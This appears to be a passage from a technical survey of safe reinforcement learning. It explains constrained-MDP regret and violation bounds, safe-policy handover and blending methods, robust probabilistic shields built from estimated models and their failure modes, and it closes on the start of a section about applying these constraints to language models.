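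The price of this caution is regret, the total reward lost while learning. For each episode, regret counts the difference between the best permitted policy's expected reward and that of the policy the agent ran. A robot that always takes the long route loses 2 per trip. Over $K$ episodes, the regret of OptPess-LP is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with $K$. Four times as many episodes double the total loss, so the average loss per episode halves. The division by $d-c_0$ means that an agent with little room below the limit may learn slowly.

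The bounds are also large. When the margin $d-c_0$ is at most 1, the algorithm may run $\pi_0$ alone for on the order of $H^4|S|^3|A|/(d-c_0)^2$ episodes. For ten states, four actions, ten steps and a margin of 1, that is 40 million episodes before constants and logarithmic factors. The actual number may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee one that is practical for a physical robot.

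### Tightening the limit

A designer who knows no safe policy can still aim below the limit. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the limit $d$ with $d-\kappa$. After $T$ samples, the error of its primal-dual method is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, and $\kappa$ is chosen to be of the same order and large enough to cover that error. In the two-route example with $\kappa = 0.01$, the robot aims for a collision rate of 0.04, so it can exceed its target by 0.01 without breaking the limit. It takes the short route on 40% of trips and earns 7.6, compared with 8 under the exact limit.

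The method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples to come within $\epsilon$ of the best reward, compared with $1/\epsilon^5$ for the best earlier method with zero violation. In a simulated queue, averaged over 200 runs, the version with tightened constraints met both constraints and earned about the same reward as the version without tightening. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin, and the algorithm takes the size of that margin as an input.

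This guarantee does not cover safety during learning. The samples come from a simulator that returns the next state for any state and action the learner chooses, so the learner can simulate any number of collisions. The guarantee also holds only on average over training runs, so a single run may return a policy that exceeds the limit.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) removes the need for the simulator. Its agent learns by running episodes in the environment and, with high probability, returns a policy with zero violation after on the order of $|S||A|H^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, where $\zeta$ measures how far below the limit a policy can stay. This matches the known lower bound for learners with a simulator. But the zero-violation guarantee again covers only the returned policy, so the agent may violate the constraint in the real environment while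 it collects data.

### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Liu and colleagues also considered an agent that knows no safe policy, only that one exists with a given cost $c_0$. Their second algorithm tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks over time, and its total violation stays below a constant however many episodes it runs. This sounds nearly as good as zero, but their total lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. Suppose the robot alternates between the two routes, as it did under the oscillating multiplier, with a limit of 0.05:

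| Episode | Route | Expected cost | Cost minus limit | Breach only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Long | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Short | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Long | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 0.00 | 0.10 |

If the robot continues like this for 4,000 episodes, the total that lets cautious episodes cancel breaches is still zero, while the total that counts only breaches has reached 100. Caution in episode 2 does not help a pedestrian who was hit in episode 1, so the breach-only total is the right one for most safety rules.

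*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm whose total breach provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes, $K$, even when episodes under the cost limit don't offset those over it. The algorithm combines the entropy bonus and shrinking multiplier of the regularised loop with optimistic estimates of the unknown environment. The bound on the total breach is of order $K^{0.93}$, so the bound on the average breach shrinks only as $K^{-0.07}$, and halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. The same result limits the number of episodes that exceed the cost limit by more than $\epsilon$ to the order of $K^{0.93}/\epsilon$. Most episodes are therefore approximately safe in the long run, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones.

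The simulations used a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety were designed to conflict. The ordinary primal-dual algorithm breached the limit repeatedly throughout the run. Adjusting its step size changed the speed of its oscillations but not their size. The regularised version's oscillations died down, but the researchers had tuned its settings by hand because the theoretical ones needed too many episodes to show a benefit.

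*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) improved on this by adding a safety margin that starts large and decays. When only breaches count, safe episodes cannot cancel them out, so the margin has to cover the error in each episode, not just in total. The margin therefore decays no faster than the error does. The total of all breaches stays constant up to logarithmic factors, and the lost reward grows as $T^{5/6}$ over $T$ episodes. The agent needs no known safe policy, but the designer must specify how far inside the limits some policy stays. The guarantee still allows breaches early in training.

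Costs can also cancel within an episode, when a low-cost step offsets a high-cost one. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by limiting the mean cost of each step. Its algorithm may exceed these limits while exploring, but the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In return, it assumes only that some safe policy exists from the initial state, and the agent need not know that policy.

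### What "zero violation" means in these theorems

The theorems of Liu and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Zuo and colleagues concern expected cost, as do those in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. In the labelled two-route example, the robot collided 1,000 times while learning about door A, but it committed no violation as these theorems define it, because its expected cost never exceeded 0.05. Even the breach-only total would be zero. All five works also assume that a strictly feasible policy exists, so their theorems, like the Lagrangian ones, do not cover a limit of zero.

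The step-wise formulation comes closer to a hard constraint. If the limit on every step were zero and costs could not be negative, any positive cost would breach it. But its algorithm still allows breaches during exploration. A single known safe policy is a much weaker requirement than the complete safety model behind a classical shield, but it also gives a much weaker guarantee.

### Handing control back to a safe policy

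Liu and colleagues' method works only for problems small enough to tabulate. SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, extends the use of a known safe policy to robots with continuous states and actions. The safe policy may come from recorded data or from pessimistic training in a simulator. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the safe policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise the safe policy chooses the action. For example, with a limit of 5 and a cost so far of 3, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 1.5 but not one with 2.5 (ignoring discounting).

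The future-cost estimate includes a penalty wherever the learned model of the environment is uncertain, much like SPiDR's penalty for disagreement between simulators. Between real episodes, the agent trains in the learned model, where a run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over. The agent then receives, as its reward, a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would have earned, so it learns to avoid handovers when it can safely do better.

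Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their method SOOPER meets the expected-cost limit in every episode. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, dynamics that vary smoothly at a known rate, model error bars that always contain the true values, and a policy that meets the limit under every initially plausible model. The experiments use neural networks in place of the models that the theory describes. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was safer and performed better than earlier methods on simulated benchmarks, and they also tested it on real hardware.

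The rule can be stricter than the limit requires. In the two-route example, a short trip has an expected cost of 0.1, so SOOPER would refuse every one of them and the robot would earn 6, although taking half of them is within the limit. (The example lacks the smooth dynamics that the proof of optimality assumes.)

### Blending a learned action with a safe one

A sudden handover can make learning harder, because the agent, as with a post-shield, gets little information about which of its rejected proposals was better. AutoSafe, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, propose, mixes the two actions gradually:

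$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a blending weight between 0 and 1, not a Lagrange multiplier. It is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at the boundary, where the safe controller takes over completely. The agent also learns how sharply the weight rises. Halfway to the boundary, the weight is 0.38 at a sharpness of 1 and 0.08 at a sharpness of 5. Blending also reduces exploration noise, because it multiplies the random variation in the learned action by $1-\lambda$.

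Cao and colleagues aim to enforce a hard constraint on the state at every step. They assume that the agent observes the full state and that the designer has used a model of the system to build a safe controller and a monitor that measures the distance to the constraint boundary. They compared AutoSafe with seven other methods on four simulated tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the average number of violations for four of the methods. SAC is the underlying learning algorithm without safety measures, and SimplexRL switches abruptly to a safe controller.

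| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose control | Quadrotor | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 74.4 | 24.4 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian | 99.2 | 23.6 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| SimplexRL | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AutoSafe's return on the quadrotor was 741, compared with 17.5 for SimplexRL. SimplexRL did slightly better on glucose control, and the difference on the quadruped was well within the variation between runs. In a separate cart-pole test, the learner had to move the cart to a target up to 20 centimetres from the position the safe controller steered towards. For the more distant targets, interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps with abrupt switching, while with blending the agent kept reducing its reliance on the safe controller. AutoSafe also learned safely on a physical cart-pole in three runs.

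The zero violation counts are experimental results, however, and blending itself guarantees little. The motors can carry out a blend of two permitted actions, but the blend may not be safe. If the learned policy swerves left around a pillar and the safe controller swerves right, an even blend drives straight into it. Safety therefore depends on the safe controller finally taking over at the boundary. SimplexRL relies on the same kind of takeover and still averaged 50 violations on the quadrotor, so a certified controller was not enough to prevent violations there.

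### Learning from records without violations

An agent that learns offline commits no violations during training, because it trains only on recorded data and does not act until it is deployed. Most offline safety methods need many recorded violations to learn where the danger begins, but careful operators produce few because they stop a robot before it hits the wall. The data therefore contain states that look safe but from which a collision is already unavoidable, such as the earlier car 5 metres from a wall at 8 metres per second. A method that treats all recorded states as safe will learn to enter these dangerous ones too.

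*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROCO, which fills the gap with a written description of the rule. A large language model, instructed to be stricter than the rule, turns the description into a cost function. PROCO also trains several models of the environment on the recorded data and uses them to simulate what could happen next from recorded states. It keeps the simulated runs that end in a violation and uses them to learn a reachability value for each state, taking the worst prediction among the models. An existing offline method then trains the policy with these values.

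One theorem shows that PROCO recognises every state from which a violation is unavoidable, provided that one of the learned models is exactly right and the violation always comes within a fixed number of steps. Xue and colleagues concede that learned models are rarely that accurate. A second theorem allows for model error and explains why the cost function is strict. The strictness makes the unsafe region start earlier, so the simulation needs fewer steps to reach it and errors have less time to build up.

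PROCO was tested on 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks in combination with three existing offline methods. The most successful combination used FISOR, a method designed for hard constraints. Adding PROCO raised the number of tasks on which FISOR met the safety criterion from 0 to 15, but lowered its normalised reward from 0.50 to 0.14. The criterion allowed an average cost of up to 10 per episode, and the combination averaged 6 across all tasks. Its reported cost was zero on only two tasks, both with speed limits, so on most tasks the trained policies did not satisfy a hard constraint.

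The training data also included a small number of violations. Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the generated cost function, and safety was poor when they skipped this check. They made the rest safe by deleting violations from existing datasets, so it may still contain more near misses than a careful operator would have recorded.

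## What happens when a shield's model is estimated or wrong?

A designer who doesn't know the transitions or their probabilities can also estimate them from recorded experience to build the shield's model. Standard statistical methods can bound the sampling error in these estimates, but not the error from a camera that measures the robot's position incorrectly or from a list of unsafe states with one missing.

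### Twenty clean trips

Suppose the designer in the two-route example doesn't know that the short route has a collision probability of 0.1, and tests it with 20 trips. The chance that all 20 end without a collision is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A shield that uses the observed rate of zero as its point estimate then permits every short trip, even under a hard constraint. If the limit is 0.05, the shield also permits every short trip after one collision in the 20, because the estimate is then exactly 0.05. The chance of at most one collision is about 39%, and when that happens, the robot goes on to collide at twice the permitted rate.

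The risk grows with the number of routes. If the designer tests eight routes like this one, the chance that at least one has a clean record is about 65%, and the robot can use any dangerous route that the shield has wrongly cleared.

A Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of probabilities that are compatible with the record. For a two-sided 95% interval, the upper bound is the collision probability at which a record this good or better would have a 2.5% chance. After $N$ trips without a collision, the bound $u$ solves $(1-u)^N = 0.025$, so

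$$u = 1 - 0.025^{1/N}.$$

For 20 trips, this gives a bound of about 0.17. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes 72 trips without a collision. The real short route would cause about seven collisions in 72 trips, with about a one in 2,000 chance of causing none.

If the designer knows that the long route is safe, a budget shield using the bound of 0.17 lets the robot take the short route on 30% of its trips. The true collision rate is then 0.03, and the average reward is 7.2 instead of 8. If the limit is zero, the shield never permits the short route, because the bound stays positive after any finite number of trips.

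Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, criticise the statistics in leading verification tools as quite naive, and the choice of confidence interval makes a large difference. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any bounded quantity and does not account for how little rare events vary from sample to sample. With Hoeffding's inequality, the designer needs 738 clean trips to bring the upper bound down to 0.05, about ten times as many as with Clopper–Pearson.

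### From samples to a robust shield

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extends the violation budget to estimated probabilities. The designer builds it in four steps:

1. **Sampling.** The designer runs a simulator $N$ times for each state and action and counts which state comes next. A simulator of the safety abstraction is enough.
2. **Intervals.** The designer computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for every transition. If each interval has a probability of at most $\tau$ of missing the true value and there are $\psi$ transitions, all the intervals are correct together with probability at least $1-\psi\tau$.
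3. **Worst-case risk.** Robust value iteration computes a risk value for each state, which is 1 if the rule has already been broken there and otherwise
$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\beta(s').$$
Here $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ contains all the distributions that fit the intervals, and the state includes the automaton's record of the rule.
4. **Budget.** The agent divides its violation budget as it does when the probabilities are known, but the expected next budget must not exceed the current one even under the worst distribution in $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$.

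When the permitted error is divided among many intervals, the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of intervals. A grid of 225 cells with five actions has at most about 253,000 transitions, so an overall confidence of 0.95 leaves each interval an error probability of about two in ten million. The number of clean trials needed for an upper bound of 0.05 then rises from 72 for a single interval to 315.

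With too little data, it may be impossible to build a shield. If the robot has driven each route 20 times without a collision and the designer doesn't know which transitions exist, the upper bound on risk is at least 0.17 for both routes, so no policy provably meets a limit of 0.05. If the designer knows that the long route has no transition to a collision, its risk is zero and the shield is available immediately.

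### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem covers every policy the shield accepts, including those the agent tries during training. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, each of these policies breaks the rule with probability at most $p$, the starting budget.

The confidence level applies to the data set as a whole. At 0.95, up to one data set in 20 may produce an interval that misses the true value, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about the resulting shield, however long the robot uses it. Before anyone has collected the data, the probability of a violation in a given run is therefore at most $0.05 + 0.95p$, which is just under 0.1 for $p = 0.05$ and still 0.05 for $p = 0$. A designer who wants something close to a hard constraint has to raise the confidence as well as lower $p$. In the grid example, raising the confidence from 0.95 to 0.999999 increases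 the number of trials only from 315 to 526.

Another theorem bounds how much reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy for the true environment. For discounted returns, the loss as a share of the full range of possible returns is at most

$$\epsilon_\beta + \gamma^T + \frac{T\eta + \Delta}{\kappa + T\eta + \Delta},$$

where the designer may pick the $T$ that makes the sum smallest. The term $\epsilon_\beta$ is zero if the risk values are exact. The model error $\eta$ is the largest total-variation distance between a true distribution and a plausible one, and $\Delta$ is the largest resulting error in the risk values. The margin $\kappa$ measures how far below the limit some policy stays under every plausible model. The proof constructs a policy that follows the best safe policy for $T$ steps and then switches to the safest known behaviour. A later switch costs less reward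 but gives the model error more time to accumulate.

This bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.001$, and with $\epsilon_\beta$ and $\Delta$ set to zero, it allows a loss of about 90% of the range. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.00001 lowers this to about 9%, but requires about 10,000 times as many samples, because interval widths shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The theorem also requires $\kappa > 0$, which excludes a limit of zero, although the soundness theorem covers that case if the risk value of the starting state is exactly zero.

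The software is more restrictive than the theory. It adds the same margin to the risk value of every next state, much as ProSh does. If even a margin of zero doesn't fit the budget, the software replaces the agent's choice with a precomputed safe one.

### Testing the robust shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in three environments, each in two variants.

| Environment | What breaks the rule | Required probability of compliance |
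|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Using the fast mode more than 50 times | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, alternative | A danger level above 20 | 0.5 |
| Colour-bomb grid | Entering a bomb cell | 0.5 |
| Colour-bomb grid, temporal rule | Touching a bomb without a prompt two-step stay with a medic | 0.99 |
| Pacman | Meeting the ghost | 0.95 |
| Slippery Pacman | Meeting the ghost | 0.5 |

Four of the six rules allow a violation in half of all runs. In the original media-streaming task, the rule counts only the agent's own choices, so the task hardly tests risk estimation.

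The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each state-action pair, with an overall confidence of 0.95. On the colour-bomb grid, 20,000 samples per pair amount to 22.5 million simulated moves. They compared two robust shields, one with a known transition graph and one without, against two versions of the budget shield from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One version used the true probabilities and the other used point estimates.

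With small and moderate samples, the point-estimate shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required probability. The robust shields met it wherever the researchers could build them. In some environments, including slippery Pacman, small samples gave intervals too wide for any shield to reach the required probability. When the graph was unknown, the designer also needed a minimum number of samples to establish which transitions exist. With more samples, the robust shields' rewards approached those of the shield with the true model.

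Each evaluation used 15 episodes, which is enough to check some of these rules but far too few for others. If the required probability is 0.5, a policy that complies in 12 of the 15 episodes has a 95% confidence interval entirely above the requirement. If it is 0.95, even 15 compliant episodes show only that the probability of compliance is above about 0.78. A policy that breaks the rule in 10% of its runs has a 21% chance of a perfect score. Confirming 0.95 at the same confidence level requires 72 episodes without a violation, and confirming 0.99 requires 368. The researchers averaged the scores over training and three random seeds, which adds episodes, but from different policies.

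Failure is easier to establish than compliance. A policy whose true probability of compliance was 0.95 would break the rule in five or more of 15 episodes only about once in 1,600 evaluations. The experiment is therefore better evidence that point estimates are unsafe than that the robust shields meet the two strictest rules. The claim that the shields meet those two rules rests on the theorem.

### Estimating the model while the agent learns

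All of this sampling takes place in a simulator that the designer can start in any state. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead build the shield from the agent's own experience and recompute it every 1,000 episodes. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Their shield permits an action if some continuation keeps the chance of a violation over the next $h$ steps below 0.05. If no action qualifies, it permits every action whose chance of a violation is within 0.01 of the lowest available.

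A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax it. Before the first trip, the interval for the short route's collision probability runs from nearly 0 to 1. A shield with a fixed threshold blocks the route, so the interval never narrows. A budget shield with a limit of 0.05 would still allow the route on 5% of trips, as in the labelled two-route example. Brorholt and colleagues use thresholds, and their agent escapes the deadlock by picking a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield has blocked that action. This may be reasonable under an average limit, but it rules out a hard constraint during training.

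The experiments covered 21 configurations in five small environments, with each run repeated 100 times. The adaptive shields usually allowed about as many violations as a shield with the true model. But robust shields did not always lead to safer final policies than optimistic ones, which assume the most favourable probabilities in each interval. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the agent first found an imperfect route, and its data made that route look safer than the unexplored alternatives, so the robust shield kept the agent on it.

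Shields with a short lookahead missed later risks. In an environment with two long roads, one safe and one more profitable, shields with lookaheads of up to 75 steps let the agent take the profitable road, and 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe. In another environment, where an agent collected rewards near a gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

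Updating the shield more often did not reliably help either. In the aircraft task, 12.9% of episodes were unsafe when the shield changed every 250 episodes and 7.0% when it changed every 2,000. Each update in effect changes the agent's environment, so the agent has to adapt its policy.

The default method for computing intervals, linearly updating intervals, has no statistical guarantee. Suppose the upper bound starts at 1, with the weight that Brorholt and colleagues used, and 1,000 collisions then occur in 10,000 trips. The upper bound becomes 0.1009, only 0.0009 above the observed rate, although the standard error is 0.003. If the true probability were 0.1, the bound would be too low in more than a third of data sets of this size. Brorholt and colleagues also tested intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which do have a guarantee, but these sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

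### Building a shield from a fixed data set

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) presents a shield built only from previously collected data. The method computes Hoeffding intervals for the transition probabilities, then uses them to find each action's worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. The shield permits only actions for which this probability exceeds a threshold. With high probability, every permitted action also meets the threshold in the true environment, provided that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Like other shields with fixed thresholds, this one does not account for risks the agent has already taken.

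The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times at each data-set size. At every size, the average of the ten worst runs with a shield was better than the average of all runs without one. On a frozen lake with holes, agents with small data sets learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal.

Galesloot and colleagues judged safety mainly by whether the average return was negative, since only unsafe states carried negative rewards. A negative average proves that the policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state, but an unsafe policy can still have a positive average if rewards from successful runs outweigh the penalties.

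### A transition that nobody has observed

Brorholt et al. and Galesloot et al. both assume that the designer knows the transition graph. If the graph omits a real transition, the model gives that transition a probability of zero regardless of the data. In principle the designer could learn the graph from samples, but no finite number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible.

The usual remedy is to assume that every transition that exists has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. A transition that exists then stays unobserved through $N$ trials with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^N$. To keep this below $\delta$, the designer needs

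$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

trials, the count that *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses. For $\delta = 0.05$, this is 299 trials if $p_{\min}$ is 0.01 and about three million if it is one in a million.

If the assumption is wrong, the designer can be confident in a shield that permits unsafe actions. Suppose the designer sets $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and a route has a collision probability of 0.0001 per trip. The robot has a 97% chance of completing 299 trips without a collision, after which the designer concludes that a collision is impossible. A strict shield then permits the route without restriction, and over 10,000 trips the chance of at least one collision is about 63%.

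The designer could keep the unobserved transition in the model with its Clopper–Pearson upper bound. The shield is then sound without any assumption about $p_{\min}$, but it can't certify a limit of exactly zero. For a hard constraint, the list of possible transitions therefore has to come from a source other than the data, such as physics or the building's layout.

### A safety abstraction that leaves something out

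A shield for Pacman can ignore the coins, because they affect the reward but not the ghost. This reduces the model to 4,624 states, whereas the coins alone have up to $2^{28}$ arrangements. Such a simplification is valid only if the states merged into one abstract state have the same safety labels, offer the same actions and lead to each abstract state with the same probabilities.

Suppose a warehouse robot's abstraction records its position but not its load. At a certain corner, the robot skids into a shelf with probability 0.001 when unloaded and 0.05 when loaded. If the robot is loaded in 10% of the samples, the estimated skid probability converges to 0.0059. More data narrow the confidence interval around this average and rule out the loaded robot's true risk of 0.05 with increasing confidence. If the robot then learns that carrying loads earns more reward, it may be loaded on every trip,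 and its risk at the corner would be more than eight times the estimate.

Designers can look for this error by comparing data recorded with and without a factor the abstraction leaves out, such as a load. If skids are much more common with a load than without one, the abstraction should include the load. This test works only for recorded factors, so it can't show that tyre pressure matters if the robot never logged it.

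An abstraction can preserve safety and still weaken the theory's guarantees about reward. The reward-loss theorem assumes that the history of abstract states and actions determines the full history, but soundness does not depend on this assumption. The Pacman task meets the condition because Pacman's past positions determine which coins are left. The alternative media-streaming task appears not to meet it, because the shield ignores a buffer whose level changes at random.

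### Misreading the current state

A shield with a correct model can still permit unsafe actions if it looks up the wrong state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with conformal prediction, which replaces a classifier's single predicted state with a set of possible states. The designer runs the classifier on labelled images it hasn't trained on and chooses how inclusive the sets must be to contain the true state with probability $1-\alpha$. The shield then permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set. In the circuit example, if the camera image could show the car in either B or D, the set is $\{B, D\}$, and the shield forbids "fast" because it is unsafe in B.

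In the case study, a small simulated robot stood in for an aircraft that has to follow the centreline of a taxiway. The researchers collected 5,500 camera images and used 60% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. The network had to identify which of 15 states the aircraft was in, each combining one of five sideways positions with one of three headings. The aircraft could steer left, steer right or go straight, and it failed if it left the taxiway or turned too far. If no action was safe in every state in the set, the aircraft was stuck and the run ended.

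Scarbro and colleagues set the coverage $1-\alpha$ to 0.95, 0.99 or 0.995 and the shield's risk threshold $\lambda$ to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with a lookahead of five steps. They calculated the outcomes of runs of up to 30 steps. Failure was generally less likely with conformal prediction than with a shield that relied on the network's single answer. At a coverage of 0.95, the aircraft rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with that shield. Higher coverage produced larger prediction sets, and the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

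These results come from a probabilistic model of the perception errors, based on how often the network predicted each set for each true state in the test images. The model draws errors independently at each step, but real errors may persist, since glare that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. At a coverage of 0.995, the 825 calibration images should also contain only about four misses, too few to show much about where misses occur.

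Two guarantees are at issue here. The global guarantee concerns a whole run. If the aircraft always identifies its state correctly, starts safely and never gets stuck, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most

$$1-(1-\lambda)^n.$$

Scarbro and colleagues prove this bound only for perfect perception, and it is weak at the thresholds they tested. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and 30 steps, the bound is about 0.96. Keeping it below 0.05 would require a threshold of about 0.0017.

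Conformal shielding aims for the local guarantee, which concerns a single action. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, a permitted action would have a risk of at most $\lambda$ over the lookahead, provided that perception is perfect and the aircraft acts as safely as possible afterwards. Scarbro and colleagues have not yet proved this guarantee. It is hard to prove because the coverage holds only for images from the same distribution as the calibration images, and the shield changes which states the aircraft visits.

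Suppose that 90% of the calibration images show the aircraft near the centreline, where the sets contain the true state 99% of the time, and the other 10% show it near the edge, where they contain it only 59% of the time. Overall coverage is then 95%, as promised. But coverage falls to 79% for an aircraft that spends half its time near the edge, where mistakes matter most. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration images with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave this to future work.

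Even with the promised coverage, the set will often miss the true state at least once during a run. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 steps is 79% at a coverage of 0.95 and 14% at 0.995. Many misses do no harm because the permitted action is still safe in the true state, but a set that can miss the true state can't guarantee that a hard constraint holds.

### Dynamics that change after deployment

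All the intervals in this section assume that the environment stays as it was during sampling. Brorholt and colleagues state this assumption, although their shield keeps updating. They mention earlier shields that adapt when the environment changes, but these need access to its equations.

Suppose the robot has made 10,000 trips by the short route, with 1,000 collisions, when someone polishes the floor and the collision probability doubles to 0.2. After another 1,000 short trips with 200 collisions, the overall rate has risen only to 0.109. The large data set keeps the interval narrow, but it also makes the interval slow to correct because the old trips outweigh the new ones. A budget shield with a limit of 0.05 therefore still allows the short route on more than 40% of trips, and the robot collides on almost 9% of all its trips.

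The designer could use only the 100 most recent short trips. With 20 collisions among them, the upper bound is about 0.29, and the shield cuts the short route to 17% of trips. But using so few trips reduces reward even when the floor hasn't changed. Ten collisions in 100 trips give an upper bound of 0.18, and the robot may take the short route on only 28% of its trips instead of nearly half.

The robot has about 20 collisions before anyone can detect the change from the data. This kind of monitoring is too slow for rare accidents. If the risk rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the robot may need hundreds of thousands of trips before anyone can tell. Monitoring frequent and harmless events, such as wheel slip or longer braking distances, and returning to a cautious shield when their rates leave the expected range would be more practical. This only works if the designer knows which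 events precede an accident.

### A rule with the wrong labels

A shield cannot detect a wrong safety label, just as a CMDP algorithm cannot detect a wrong cost function, and more data on transitions won't help. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe. The soundness theorem for the robust shield likewise applies only to the safety rule as written.

If a harmless state is labelled unsafe, the lost reward will probably lead someone to investigate. Labelling an unsafe state as safe produces no such signal, and the shield may even steer the agent towards that state. Suppose the long route crosses a footpath where the robot knocks someone over on 20% of trips, but the designers have labelled only collisions with shelves as unsafe. A strict shield blocks the short route and sends every trip across the footpath. Although the shield records no violations, the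 robot then causes harm twice as often as it would if it always took the short route.

An audit can find some wrong safety labels. If reviewers check 59 randomly chosen states labeled safe and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such labels are wrong. But the agent doesn't visit states at random, and one wrong label on a high-reward route can matter more than a hundred in states it never visits. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on the states the trained policy visits most, and compare the shield's records with injury reports or complaints that don't depend on its labels.

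### Which errors show up at run time

| Error | Assumption that fails | Detectable at run time? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate from few samples | The observed rate equals the true probability | Only after repeated violations | Confidence intervals and more samples |
| Interval that misses the true probability | The data set is not one of the unlucky few | Slowly, by comparing new frequencies with the interval | Higher confidence and fresh data |
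| Transition never observed | The graph is complete, or $p_{\min}$ is low enough | Only when the transition occurs, which may be the accident itself | Knowledge from outside the data, or an upper bound for unobserved transitions |
| Abstraction that omits something relevant | States that share an abstract state behave alike | Sometimes, if the robot records the missing variable | Split the data and add the variable |
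| Misperceived state | The estimated state, or the predicted set, is correct | Large sets and empty action lists reveal doubt, but confident errors stay hidden | Conformal sets, recalibration and a safe fallback |
| Changed dynamics | The environment still matches the samples | Yes for frequent events, hardly ever for rare ones | Recent data and monitoring of harmless warning signs |
| Mislabelled rule | The labels match the real harm | Not from the shield's own records if an unsafe state has a safe label | Independent review and outside incident reports |

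## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

A designer can build a warehouse robot's shield from a floor plan and a list of hazards, but nobody has a complete list of what can happen when a language-model agent writes emails, runs computer commands and buys things online. Even so, researchers have trained language models with CMDP methods since 2023, first to stop chatbots from giving harmful answers and later to control robots that follow written instructions.

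### Text generation as a CMDP

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the model as a policy that chooses the next token given all the previous ones. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is a token, and the transition appends the token to the text. The reward is usually a single score for the finished answer, so many papers treat the whole answer as one action. An episode then has only one decision, as in the two-route example.

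The cost is a score for how harmful the answer is. No sensor can detect bad medical advice the way a bumper detects a collision. People can judge harm, but training generates far more answers than they could read, so designers collect human judgements on a sample of answers and train a second network, the cost model, to predict them. The reward comes from a similar network in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on human preferences.

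For a single answer, the transitions are known exactly, but the cost function is an estimate. The shields in the previous section had the opposite problem, since they relied on an estimate of the transitions.

### Safe RLHF

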